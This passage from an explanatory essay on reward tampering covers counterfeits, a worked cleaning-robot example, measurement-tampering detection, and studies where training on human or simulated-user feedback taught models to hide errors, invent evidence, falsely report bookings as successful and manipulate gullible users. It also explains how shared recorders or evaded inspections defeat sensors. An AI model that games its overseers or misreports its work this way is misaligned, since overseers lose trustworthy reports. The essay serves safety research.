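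The definition has to include the relevant facts to cover cases such as a picture placed in front of a camera. A camera with a photograph of an apricot in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the complete state of the room is unchanged. Everitt and colleagues count the photograph as tampering because it changes the camera's relation to the plate.

### Counterfeits

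An agent that puts a wax apricot on the plate acts through S and leaves the light, the camera and the watcher alone. An agent with a real apricot uses the same path, so the path rule does not distinguish the two. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering from other ways of "gaming" a reward function, in which the agent simply reaches a state that the function mistakenly rates highly. The wax apricot seems to fit that description, since the watcher sees it clearly but misjudges it.

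The classification is not sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides unintended ways of earning reward into those that exploit a flawed scoring rule and those that exploit gaps in the environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy. For example, a designer dealing with the wax apricot could fix the scoring rule by telling the watcher to cut the fruit open before pressing the button, or fix the environment by keeping wax out of the room.

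In *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius tells how the Stoic philosopher Sphaerus maintained at the court of King Ptolemy Philopator that a wise man never holds a mere opinion. To refute him, the king had wax pomegranates put on the table. Sphaerus was fooled, and the king announced that he had assented to something false. Sphaerus answered that he had assented only to the claim that there were good grounds for thinking they were pomegranates. That claim was true, so his defence succeeds, but someone who wanted a pomegranate would still not have one. If a system's objective is that an observer should have good grounds for thinking there is fruit on the table, the system can achieve it with wax fruit.

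For a dispositionalist, colour has no equivalent of the wax pomegranate, because painting a thing green makes it green. If "apricot" replaced "green" in the dispositionalist's definition, a good wax apricot would wrongly count as an apricot, because it is disposed to look like one to normal viewers in normal light.

This limits how far the comparison with colour can help a designer. Suppose the designer could hold the medium and the observer at their normal settings, so that no action changed Θ^O or Θ^R. To make a wall look green, the system would then have to make it green, but it could still use wax to make a plate look as if it held an apricot. Separating the object from the conditions and the perceiver is therefore enough to distinguish real changes from illusions in the case of colour. The designer of the apricot task must also distinguish changes to the object that produce a real apricot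 from those that produce a fake, and only facts about apricots can supply that distinction.

People seem to mean more than an appearance when they name a kind of thing. *Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) reviews evidence that people treat categories such as "tiger" and "gold" as having an underlying reality beyond their appearance. By four or five, children judge that a cactus cannot turn into a porcupine, and by seven or eight that a raccoon cannot turn into a skunk. *To Be or Not to Be* (Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which five- and six-year-olds identified apple-shaped candy by its substance, not its shape.

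Gelman stresses that this describes how people think, and is often a bias, rather than showing what tigers or gold really are. How people think is what matters for an objective, because it determines what they are asking for. She also notes that when young children have to classify something without an adult naming it, they usually go by superficial features such as shape. Similarly, the apricot watcher wants fruit but has to judge by what they can see from where they are standing.

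Tobia (2017) complicates this picture. When asked about a liquid that seems like water but lacks its deeper properties, people agreed that it is water in one sense but ultimately not water in another. They appear to apply two sets of criteria, one superficial and one deeper. So "put an apricot on the plate" could be ambiguous. A wax apricot might satisfy somebody arranging a shop window but not somebody planning dessert. The designer has to decide which criteria the objective should use.

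More thorough observation makes counterfeiting harder. An observer who picks up the fruit will catch most wax fakes, and one who tastes it will catch nearly all of them. A system could in principle make a fake that passed these tests too, but with enough tests, supplying a real apricot becomes easier.

### Costs and detection: an invented example

Whether a system takes a shortcut depends on difficulties like these, which a diagram leaves out. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

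In an example with invented numbers, a robot earns 10 points whenever a rater, watching through a camera, reports that an office is clean. The robot loses 4 points by cleaning the office, and the rater reports a clean office as clean 95% of the time, so the expected net gain from cleaning is 0.95 × 10 − 4 = 5.5 points. The robot has three other options.

| Action | What it changes | Cost | Chance of a "clean" report | Expected net gain |
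|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the office | S, as intended | 4 | 0.95 | 5.5 |
| Put a photograph over the camera | Θ^O | 1 | 0.90 | 8 |
| Hide the dirt | S, as a counterfeit | 2 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Talk the rater round | Θ^R | 3 | 0.80 | 5 |

A robot that maximises its expected net gain covers the camera. Cleaning is the most reliable way to get a good report, but it takes so much effort that its expected net gain is lower. Persuading the rater has the lowest expected net gain, even though there is an open causal path through the rater, so a path alone does not establish an incentive.

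Now suppose that the designer adds inspections and deducts 10 points whenever one of them catches a shortcut. The robot keeps anything the report has already paid. If inspections catch the photograph with probability d, its expected net gain falls to 8 − 10d. Cleaning is better once

$$8 - 10d < 5.5, \quad \text{that is, } d > 0.25$$

For hiding the dirt, the condition is 7 − 10d < 5.5, or d > 0.15. If getting caught also cancelled the payment for the report, and detection were independent of the rater's verdict, the thresholds would drop to about 0.13 and 0.08. If the robot kept its payment but the deduction rose to 50 points, they would drop to 0.05 and 0.03.

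The designer has to meet both conditions at once. If inspections catch 30% of photographs but only 10% of hidden dirt, the photograph is worth 5 and hiding is worth 6, so the robot hides the dirt. False alarms raise both thresholds. If inspectors wrongly penalise an honest cleaning 5% of the time, the value of cleaning falls to 5 and the thresholds rise to 0.30 for the photograph and 0.20 for hiding. Persuading the rater is then worth exactly as much as cleaning.

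Greater ability could lead the robot to talk or to clean, depending on which skill improved. If it became persuasive enough to win over the rater 90% of the time, talking would be worth 6 and would beat cleaning, with no change to the office or the camera. If it became so good at cleaning that doing the job subtracted only 1 from its value, cleaning would be worth 8.5 and would beat every other option, even with no inspections.

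An inspection is also a report by an observer who sees the office through some medium. A robot that can deceive the inspector lowers the detection rate that these calculations depend on.

Rewarding actual cleanness changes the result. Assume that the robot gets 10 points if and only if the office is clean, and that cleaning always works. Cleaning is then worth 10 − 4 = 6. The photograph is worth −1, hiding the dirt −2 and persuading the rater −3, because each loses the robot points and none makes the office clean. The designer needs no inspections to make cleaning the best choice. Even if cleaning worked only half the time, it would be worth 1 and would still be the robot's best choice.

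The new payment rule still has to describe the right state. If the designer defined "clean" as having no dirt on any visible surface, and hiding the dirt always achieved this, hiding would be worth 8 and cleaning 6. The robot would still leave dirt under the rug, even though the objective concerns the world rather than anyone's report. The calculation also assumes that payment can be tied to the state of the office itself, which is a hard problem.

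Designers rarely know these numbers outside invented examples. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the reward the agent receives and the reward its designers intend. Because the size of the gap is known, the paper can measure exactly how much a remedy narrows it.

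### Objectives and triggers

The cleaning robot chooses its actions by their expected results, but some machines only appear to. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans its surroundings, and fires at any part of the camera image where the level of blue passes a threshold. An onlooker would probably think its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

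Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot shoots the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. Next he fits its camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. He concludes that it is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The robot has only a rule about when to fire, though whoever built it may have wanted fewer blue objects.

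The robot does not have a report-based objective either. If it aimed to see less blue, it could cover its own camera, and if it aimed to reduce the number of blue objects, it would resist the lens. It does neither, because blue in its camera image triggers its behaviour but is not the goal of that behaviour. A causal influence diagram of the robot would have an arrow from the camera to the laser, but no diamond-shaped utility node.

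In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagines a second robot that behaves the same way but does plan. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. Other commenters disagree about what this robot wants. One thinks it could just as well alter its camera, while another thinks it wants fewer blue cells in the world as its current model represents it. The second answer seems right for the robot Wei Dai describes, because its model contains no camera, so it can't plan to alter one. A more accurate model would include the camera, and the designer would then have to specify whether the preference was about the objects or the image.

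Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a test for telling the two robots apart. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on the right 90% of the time. If this changes to 10% and the mouse can learn of the change, it starts going left. A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater whenever the room was cold, even if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

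Alexander's robot also fails, because it would keep firing its laser at things even if the laser turned them blue. Wei Dai's robot would stop once its model included the laser's new effect.

A yes-or-no test may be too coarse for systems that partly pursue a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, to some degree of competence, than by supposing that it chooses at random. For one choice between two options, the score runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The paper also proves that the score is always 0 for a goal that the system's decisions cannot affect.

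On this measure, Alexander's robot might score well in an ordinary room, where shooting blue things usually reduces the amount of blue. The goals "fewer blue objects" and "less blue in the camera image" would predict its behaviour about equally well there. Both fail to predict its behaviour in the room with the projector, because shooting the projector would achieve either goal and the robot never does it. Watching a system only in normal conditions can therefore make a trigger look like an objective and leave it unclear which objective that would be.

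Real systems can show signs of both. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language model GPT-OSS-20B could reach a goal square in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key had no use, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%. 75% of the moves that were not the best available went towards the key. The model seems to have pursued the goal while also reacting to keys, though it may have treated the key as something it could need later. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions and that researchers should also examine a model's internals.

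A system that only has triggers can still tamper. Kenton and colleagues regard the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy no longer adapts. (A frozen language model may still adapt if somebody tells it what has changed, so it may still count as an agent.) Training in the second gridworld could therefore produce a policy that walks to the fake diamonds by habit, without representing what they do to the reward. Everitt and colleagues allow for this, since they do not assume that an agent must understand a route to use it. If somebody moved the square that adds fake diamonds, a system acting on habit would go to the old place, while one seeking reward would look for the new one.

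## Changing the medium: misleading measurements and their detection

An agent can change what the watcher sees without changing the plate or the watcher. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the simplest version of this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their idealised agent can modify its own inputs in any way, an ability they call the delusion box. If its reward arrives as part of its input, the agent can choose an input that includes the maximum reward, whatever the state of the world.

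Ring and Orseau compared agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge. An agent that wanted only accurate predictions would, like a reward-seeker, have a motive to use the delusion box, since it could show itself a blank screen forever and predict it correctly every time. But the screen also cuts off information about the environment, as the LessWrong entry *delusion box* notes, so an agent that wanted knowledge would have a reason to avoid the box. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends agents that value states of their model of the environment instead of their inputs. The model must be accurate, because an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer can come to harm even without a delusion box.

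Usually the observer is somebody else. In 2017, people giving feedback on a simulated robot hand watched it through a camera, and the hand only looked as if it was holding an object. *When Your AIs Deceive You* cites this as an early case of raters misinterpreting what they observed. Nobody had interfered with the camera, but a flat image shows little depth, so a hand in front of an object can look the same as a hand around it. In the notation of the causal model, two different states S produced the same observation O.

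The case is hard to classify because the position of the hand is part of the world state. One test is to move the camera. From the side, the gap between the hand and the object would be visible, just as the white patch looks white again once the green spotlight is off. The false grasp therefore depended on the medium, unlike a good counterfeit such as a wax apricot, which looks like an apricot from every side. The system didn't need to know anything about cameras, since training strengthened whatever movements people approved of.

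### Measurement tampering

A watcher with only one camera has nothing to check it against. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) consider systems whose work is tracked by several measurements. They define measurement tampering as manipulating those measurements to create the illusion of a good result instead of achieving one. A botched attempt may leave the measurements in conflict, which makes it easier to detect. For example, if someone fakes the picture from one of two cameras on a vault, the two pictures will not match.

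The damage to the measurement is the same whether or not the system is scheming, although the definition may suggest that it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) argues that when a model exploits a loophole in an evaluation, the validity of the measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

Roger and colleagues assume that overseers understand some of a system's behaviour well enough to rule out tampering. This might be true of a system that has so far only imitated people, but overseers may no longer be able to follow its behaviour once reinforcement learning has changed it. The benchmark therefore divides its examples into a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes don't. An example in which every measurement is good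 is called a "real positive" if the outcome is also good and a "fake positive" if the outcome is bad.

There are four datasets, all made of text.

| Dataset | What the text contains | Measurements | Hidden question | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The shine, hardness and listed name of the contents | Is the diamond still there? | 25,000 |
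| Generated stories | An AI system's plan for reaching a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Did the company make the money? | 3,825 |
| Text properties | A passage and a list of rules for rewriting it | Whether the new version contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Did the passage meet the condition in the last rule? | 5,313 |
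| Function correctness | A program, its description and some tests | Whether it passes each test | Is the program correct? | 113,560 |

In the vault, for example, a robber might take the diamond while a rock of equal hardness remains and something else interferes with the other two readings. The language model GPT-4 made up the bank stories, and its answers are used both as the auditor's findings and as the truth about the money.

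The detector starts from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements from the text. The detector also gets the measurements and information about which examples are trusted, but never the true answers for the untrusted set. The hope is that predicting the measurements requires the model to work out what happened to the diamond, so that the answer is somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. A probe is a small classifier used to read such an answer from the activations.

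Roger and colleagues score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake positive. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

### Four ideas for a detector

One simple baseline is to train the model on the trusted set, in the hope that it learns to recognise diamonds instead of good readings. The other is to train it on all the measurements, in the hope that it will at least be less confident when something strange is happening. To get an upper bound on performance, Roger and colleagues trained probes on the true answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

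Their most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, uses conflicts between measurements. If the shine reading is good and the hardness reading is bad, something has probably interfered with one of them. The technique trains a probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, then applies the probe to examples in which all the readings are good. This works if, inside the model, complete tampering looks like tampering that only partly succeeded.

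"Dirtiness" probing trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the guess that fakes will look stranger than real successes. A third technique removes the direction that best encodes "all the measurements are good" from the activations and trains a probe on what is left. Exclusion fine-tuning withholds some of the untrusted examples when training the model's overall verdict, so that the verdict may depend on the diamond but not on signs of tampering.

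On the diamonds, all four techniques beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that the techniques came close to the ceiling and in another that they did not. On the stories, the ceiling was almost perfect and no technique came close to it, though probing for evidence of tampering did best. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. On text properties, probing for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines but did not reach the ceiling. On function correctness, no technique beat the baselines.

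The best technique relies on evidence left by failed tampering, and the last two datasets contain no strong evidence of this kind. A program that passes four tests out of five, for example, is usually just faulty. One that passes all five and is still wrong is better described as a counterfeit, since nothing has come between the tests and the observer. The poor results on these datasets may therefore show little about tampering with the medium. But a real system might also tamper without leaving failed attempts, and then the best technique would have nothing to learn from.

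Even the good results come from an easy test. Roger and colleagues produced the deceptive examples themselves instead of training a system to tamper, and the datasets contain no attempts to evade the detector.

### Work on the benchmark since 2023

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up to the benchmark, relates tampering detection to the wider problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. It argues that tampering detection is more likely to succeed, though solving the wider problem would be more valuable.

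Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the experiments on the diamond and story datasets. Probing for evidence of tampering still did best, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. On the stories, at least, the technique looks considerably better than it did in 2023, when the scores were 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random differences in training the underlying predictor explain the gap, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

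Their own method, ACE, starts from the fact that two rules, "the diamond is there" and "the readings are good", fit the trusted examples equally well. It trains two classifiers that must match the labels on trusted examples and confidently disagree on some of the untrusted ones. Telling the classifiers apart is easy in this benchmark because whenever the rules conflict, the readings are good and the diamond is gone, so the overseer wants the classifier that outputs "no".

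ACE came within 0.01 of the best score on the diamonds and clearly beat the baselines on the stories. It used no measurements from the untrusted set, so it might still work on a system that never produces a failed attempt. Its weakness is that two classifiers can disagree about something irrelevant, such as the length of a story, and still fit the trusted examples. The user also has to assume a minimum rate at which the two rules disagree.

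Other researchers do without measurements and look for unusual processing inside the model. This approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, aims to flag outputs that the model reached in an abnormal way, even if nobody can describe what was abnormal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on models with built-in quirks. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues judge the approach potentially useful where mistakes do little harm, but not yet good enough where they do serious harm.

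*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares a new input with trusted examples using influence functions, which estimate how much the model's results on two examples depend on the same internal parameters. If an output depends on parameters that no trusted example relies on much, the detector flags it. A more basic obstacle, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that researchers need a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms before they can say that a model is using an unusual one. Current methods find active features instead.

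An anomaly detector rejects a good reading if it has an untypical cause, much as the philosopher Johnston denied that the spinning disc was coloured because its colour appearances had an untypical cause. The approach inherits a difficulty from Johnston's, because a system that finds a new and legitimate way to protect the diamond will also produce a good reading with an untypical cause. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar will therefore penalise such improvements.

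### Can a detector always tell the difference?

A model may predict that a plan will produce good sensor readings either because the plan will produce a good outcome or because it will corrupt the sensors. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, asks whether an efficient procedure can always tell which of these mechanisms is behind a prediction. If so, an overseer could reject plans that work by tampering, however clever they are.

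ARC's nearest thing to a counterexample comes from number theory. The Fermat test for whether a number n is prime picks a random smaller number a and checks whether

$$a^{n} \equiv a \pmod{n}$$

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. With a = 2, for instance, 7 passes because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. The number 9 fails, because 2⁹ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 8. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than each of its factors, all happen to divide 560.

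So a number can pass the test either because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number. This rarely matters for numbers chosen at random, since Carmichael numbers are so scarce. But if somebody uses the test to search for a prime with another property that few primes and many composites have, the search may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, good readings may nearly always mean good outcomes until a powerful system searches for plans that produce good readings.

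Stronger primality tests exist, such as Rabin–Miller. It uses the fact that when the square of a number leaves a remainder of 1 on division by a prime, the number itself must leave a remainder of 1 or −1. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, which is neither, yet 67² = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 cannot be prime. But ARC notes that people had the Fermat test long before they found stronger ones in the 1970s. A training process could likewise learn to predict sensor readings and never learn the harder skill of telling why those readings will be good.

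ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can tell apart. The essay nevertheless gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim is very ambitious because it would cover every possible computation, and the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence while nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

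If the claim is false, studying the model's internals or asking it what it knows (a problem called eliciting latent knowledge) may not help, because no efficient calculation would give the answer. The author finds this possibility very strange, because the system would competently corrupt its sensors while being unable, in some sense, to know that it was doing so. One fallback is to show that dangerous systems must understand their situation better than that. The 20% also concerns a worst-case guarantee. Even without one, detectors could work for years, possibly on systems well beyond human ability.

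### Raters who see only part of the work

People who rate AI systems often see only part of what happened, as the raters of the robot hand did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* works out what training on their feedback then rewards. Let s be everything that happens in one run of a task, G(s) its true value to the person, and O(s) what the person sees. From O(s) the person forms a belief B about which runs could have taken place. The value the run appears to have is

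$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

which is the average true value of the runs that the person thinks possible, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Standard training on the person's choices favours the policy with the highest average G_obs. Call that average J_obs(π) for a policy π, and call the average true value J(π). The difference between them consists of the person's mistakes:

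$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

Here Ē⁺ is how much the person overestimates runs on average, counting the other runs as zero, and Ē⁻ is the same for underestimates.

Suppose no policy both looks best and is best. The policy that looks best then looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. By the equation, it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The paper calls more overestimation "deceptive inflation". It calls less underestimation "overjustification", because the system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.

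Both failures appear in a small example about installing software, where the person sees only a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message, but the system can suppress it. When the log has no message, the person has to guess whether the system hid a failure or never tried. If they think hiding is unlikely, an empty log looks better than an error, and the system learns in training to hide errors.

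In a companion example, a successful run produces no message. A suspicious person takes the silence to mean that the system skipped the job, so training teaches the system to print a long log that the person doesn't want to read. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. A rater can't avoid both problems just by becoming more suspicious, because too much suspicion causes the second one.

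If the designer knows what the person could see and what they believed, the training method can take both into account. The paper tested this in four small simulations where standard training chose the wrong action. The corrected method chose the right one in three of them, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the system still hid errors because the person's choices did not contain enough information about what they wanted. The paper also proves that when the choices do contain enough information, a small error about the person's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Outside a simulation, though, it is hard to know anyone's beliefs even roughly. The analysis also leaves out systems that tell people directly how the work went, which is how users of language models learn about much of it.

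### What training did to human judgement

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on real people. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

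| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, with a reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

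The models' correctness barely improved. The raters didn't put in less effort, either. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The models misled people about the passages by inventing quotations and statistics as evidence for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on running their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. A single program could both obscure the raters' view of the work, because its code was hard to read, and counterfeit a correct program, because it passed their tests.

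It is now unclear how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program had cut the passages so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The training program also truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

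Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, passages with general preferences. They restored the full text, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn the task, and some other change, which they did not isolate, stopped accuracy from falling as the reward rose.

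Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain in the other two settings, so Wen and colleagues' error rates still describe what those particular models did to those raters. The rates are poor evidence that a well-run training process would do the same. The flawed version is still informative because it came close to training on appearances alone. Neither the model nor its judge could usually discover the right answer, so training could produce little except more convincing arguments. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and they note that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback.

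Wen and colleagues also tested a probe that had detected planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). On their own models, it did little better than chance. This is a reason to be less confident in the scores on the diamond and story datasets, where researchers also planted the deception.

### When more sensors help

A second camera mounted to one side would have exposed the false grasp. If sensors are fooled independently of one another, adding more makes it less likely that a deception fools them all. When each of k sensors is fooled with probability p, the chance that all of them are fooled is pᵏ. With p = 0.1, three sensors reduce this chance to one in a thousand.

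The calculation changes if a single event can defeat all the sensors together. If that happens with probability c, the chance that all of them are fooled becomes

$$c + (1-c)\,p^{k}$$

When c = 0.02, the chance is about 2.1% with three sensors and 2% with ten. Adding sensors beyond the first few barely lowers it, so the designer would do better to reduce c.

The problem is worse when a system chooses its actions for their effect on the report, because c is then no longer a matter of chance. Suppose the cleaning robot from the earlier invented example still loses 4 points by cleaning, but now earns its 10 points only if the view from every camera passes as clean. A clean office passes on each camera 95% of the time. Using a photograph instead loses the robot 1 point per camera and works 90% of the time, and all these chances are independent. If the cameras share a recorder, the robot could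 instead alter the recording, which also loses it 1 point and works 90% of the time.

| Cameras | Clean the office | Put a photograph over every camera | Alter the shared recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 8.0 |

With three cameras, cleaning the office is a better strategy than covering them with photographs. The extra cameras also make cleaning less valuable, because a clean office now has to pass three imperfect checks. Even a hundred cameras would give no protection against tampering with the recorder they share. Sensors are independent only if each has a separate path to the observer, including the storage and whatever summarises the results.

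ARC raises an extreme form of this problem. If a sensor reading is just whatever is stored in a dataset in a data centre, a system that gained control of the data centre could rewrite every reading at once, along with any evidence that it had done so.

Sensors can also fail together because they all measure the same thing. Three cameras that record only the visible surfaces of an office will all miss dirt under the rug. A different kind of check, such as weighing what the robot has swept up, would work better. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), which concerns data analysis in general, suggests why. It distinguishes an error in recording a quantity from a change in the process that produces it, and treats the two as different interventions on a causal diagram. For example, a real rise in a room's temperature will melt butter, but a wrong thermometer reading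 will not. Checking an outcome's further effects can therefore reveal a false measurement, unless somebody fakes those effects too.

Disagreement between sensors can also help when probing for evidence of tampering. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar idea to automated judges. Several judges score the same responses, and the prompts on which they disagree most are used for further training. To check that the benefit comes from disagreement and not just from the difficulty of those prompts, the paper compares them with others that received similar overall scores. The method can only direct attention to errors that at least one judge notices. If the same invented statistic convinces every judge, they agree, and the method misses it.

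ARC nevertheless takes hardened, redundant sensors seriously as a defence. The sensors only need to be harder to fool than the task is to do. Other AI systems could help design them and look for weaknesses. Overseers could also reject any plan whose records contain something odd that an honest system could have avoided. A plan might get round many separate sensors by creating another agent to defeat them, but overseers could watch specifically for such delegation.

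Apart from the data centre, the author mainly worries about relying on such a defence for long. If the most capable systems would tamper whenever they could, safety would depend on the defenders continuing to outmatch them, and one mistaken assumption about a sensor could be enough to end that advantage. Many tasks also offer few measurements early enough to be useful. A vault can have a camera, a scale and a guard, but someone who wants to know whether pension advice was sound may have to wait thirty years for the first independent measurement.

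## Changing the observer: raters, graders and self-scoring

A rater has changed if they would have rejected an answer on Monday but approve the same answer on Friday, having read it just as carefully. One can therefore test whether a system has changed its observer by keeping the evidence the same and comparing the observer's reports before and after. A rater who approves a failed installation because the error doesn't appear in the log has not changed in this sense, since they would still reject the installation if they saw the error.

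Threats, flattery, arguments and training courses can all change how a person responds to the same evidence. Similarly, changing an automated grader's program or its weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) can change how it responds.

### Training on simulated users

Companies that run chatbots get free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users and have commercial reasons to train on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what this training might produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. They used the conversations with especially good or bad ratings as training examples and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

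| Setting | How the simulated user responds | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards support for it | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket | Dislikes hearing about errors, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To say the booking succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
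| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, enjoys it if they do, and then rates later replies more highly | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Only the third setting clearly changes the observer, because the model's advice leads to an experience that raises the user's ratings of whatever it says next. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. In the booking setting, the model mainly exploits what the user cannot see. In the therapy and politics settings, it mostly works out what each user already approves of and supplies it, which is closer to finding a favourable observer than to changing one.

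Real users vary, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they could give a harmful reply a good rating. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not say that the gameable users were gullible. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

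Studies of real people give mixed evidence on whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one experiment in which messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made little difference. But the model in the therapy setting only had to identify which users would reward encouragement, not find the perfect words for each person.

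The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, in amounts up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying with this filtering but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

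These experiments show what happens when a model is trained on exploitable ratings, but not how many real people would give such ratings. Paid raters are also harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, though it can still learn what gets high ratings from raters in general.

### Which version of the user should count?

If a system can change its user's preferences, a designer has to decide whether to serve the preferences the user has now or the ones they will have later. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the symbol θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. It corresponds to Θ^R in the causal model. One apparently reasonable objective lets the person judge each step as it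 happens:

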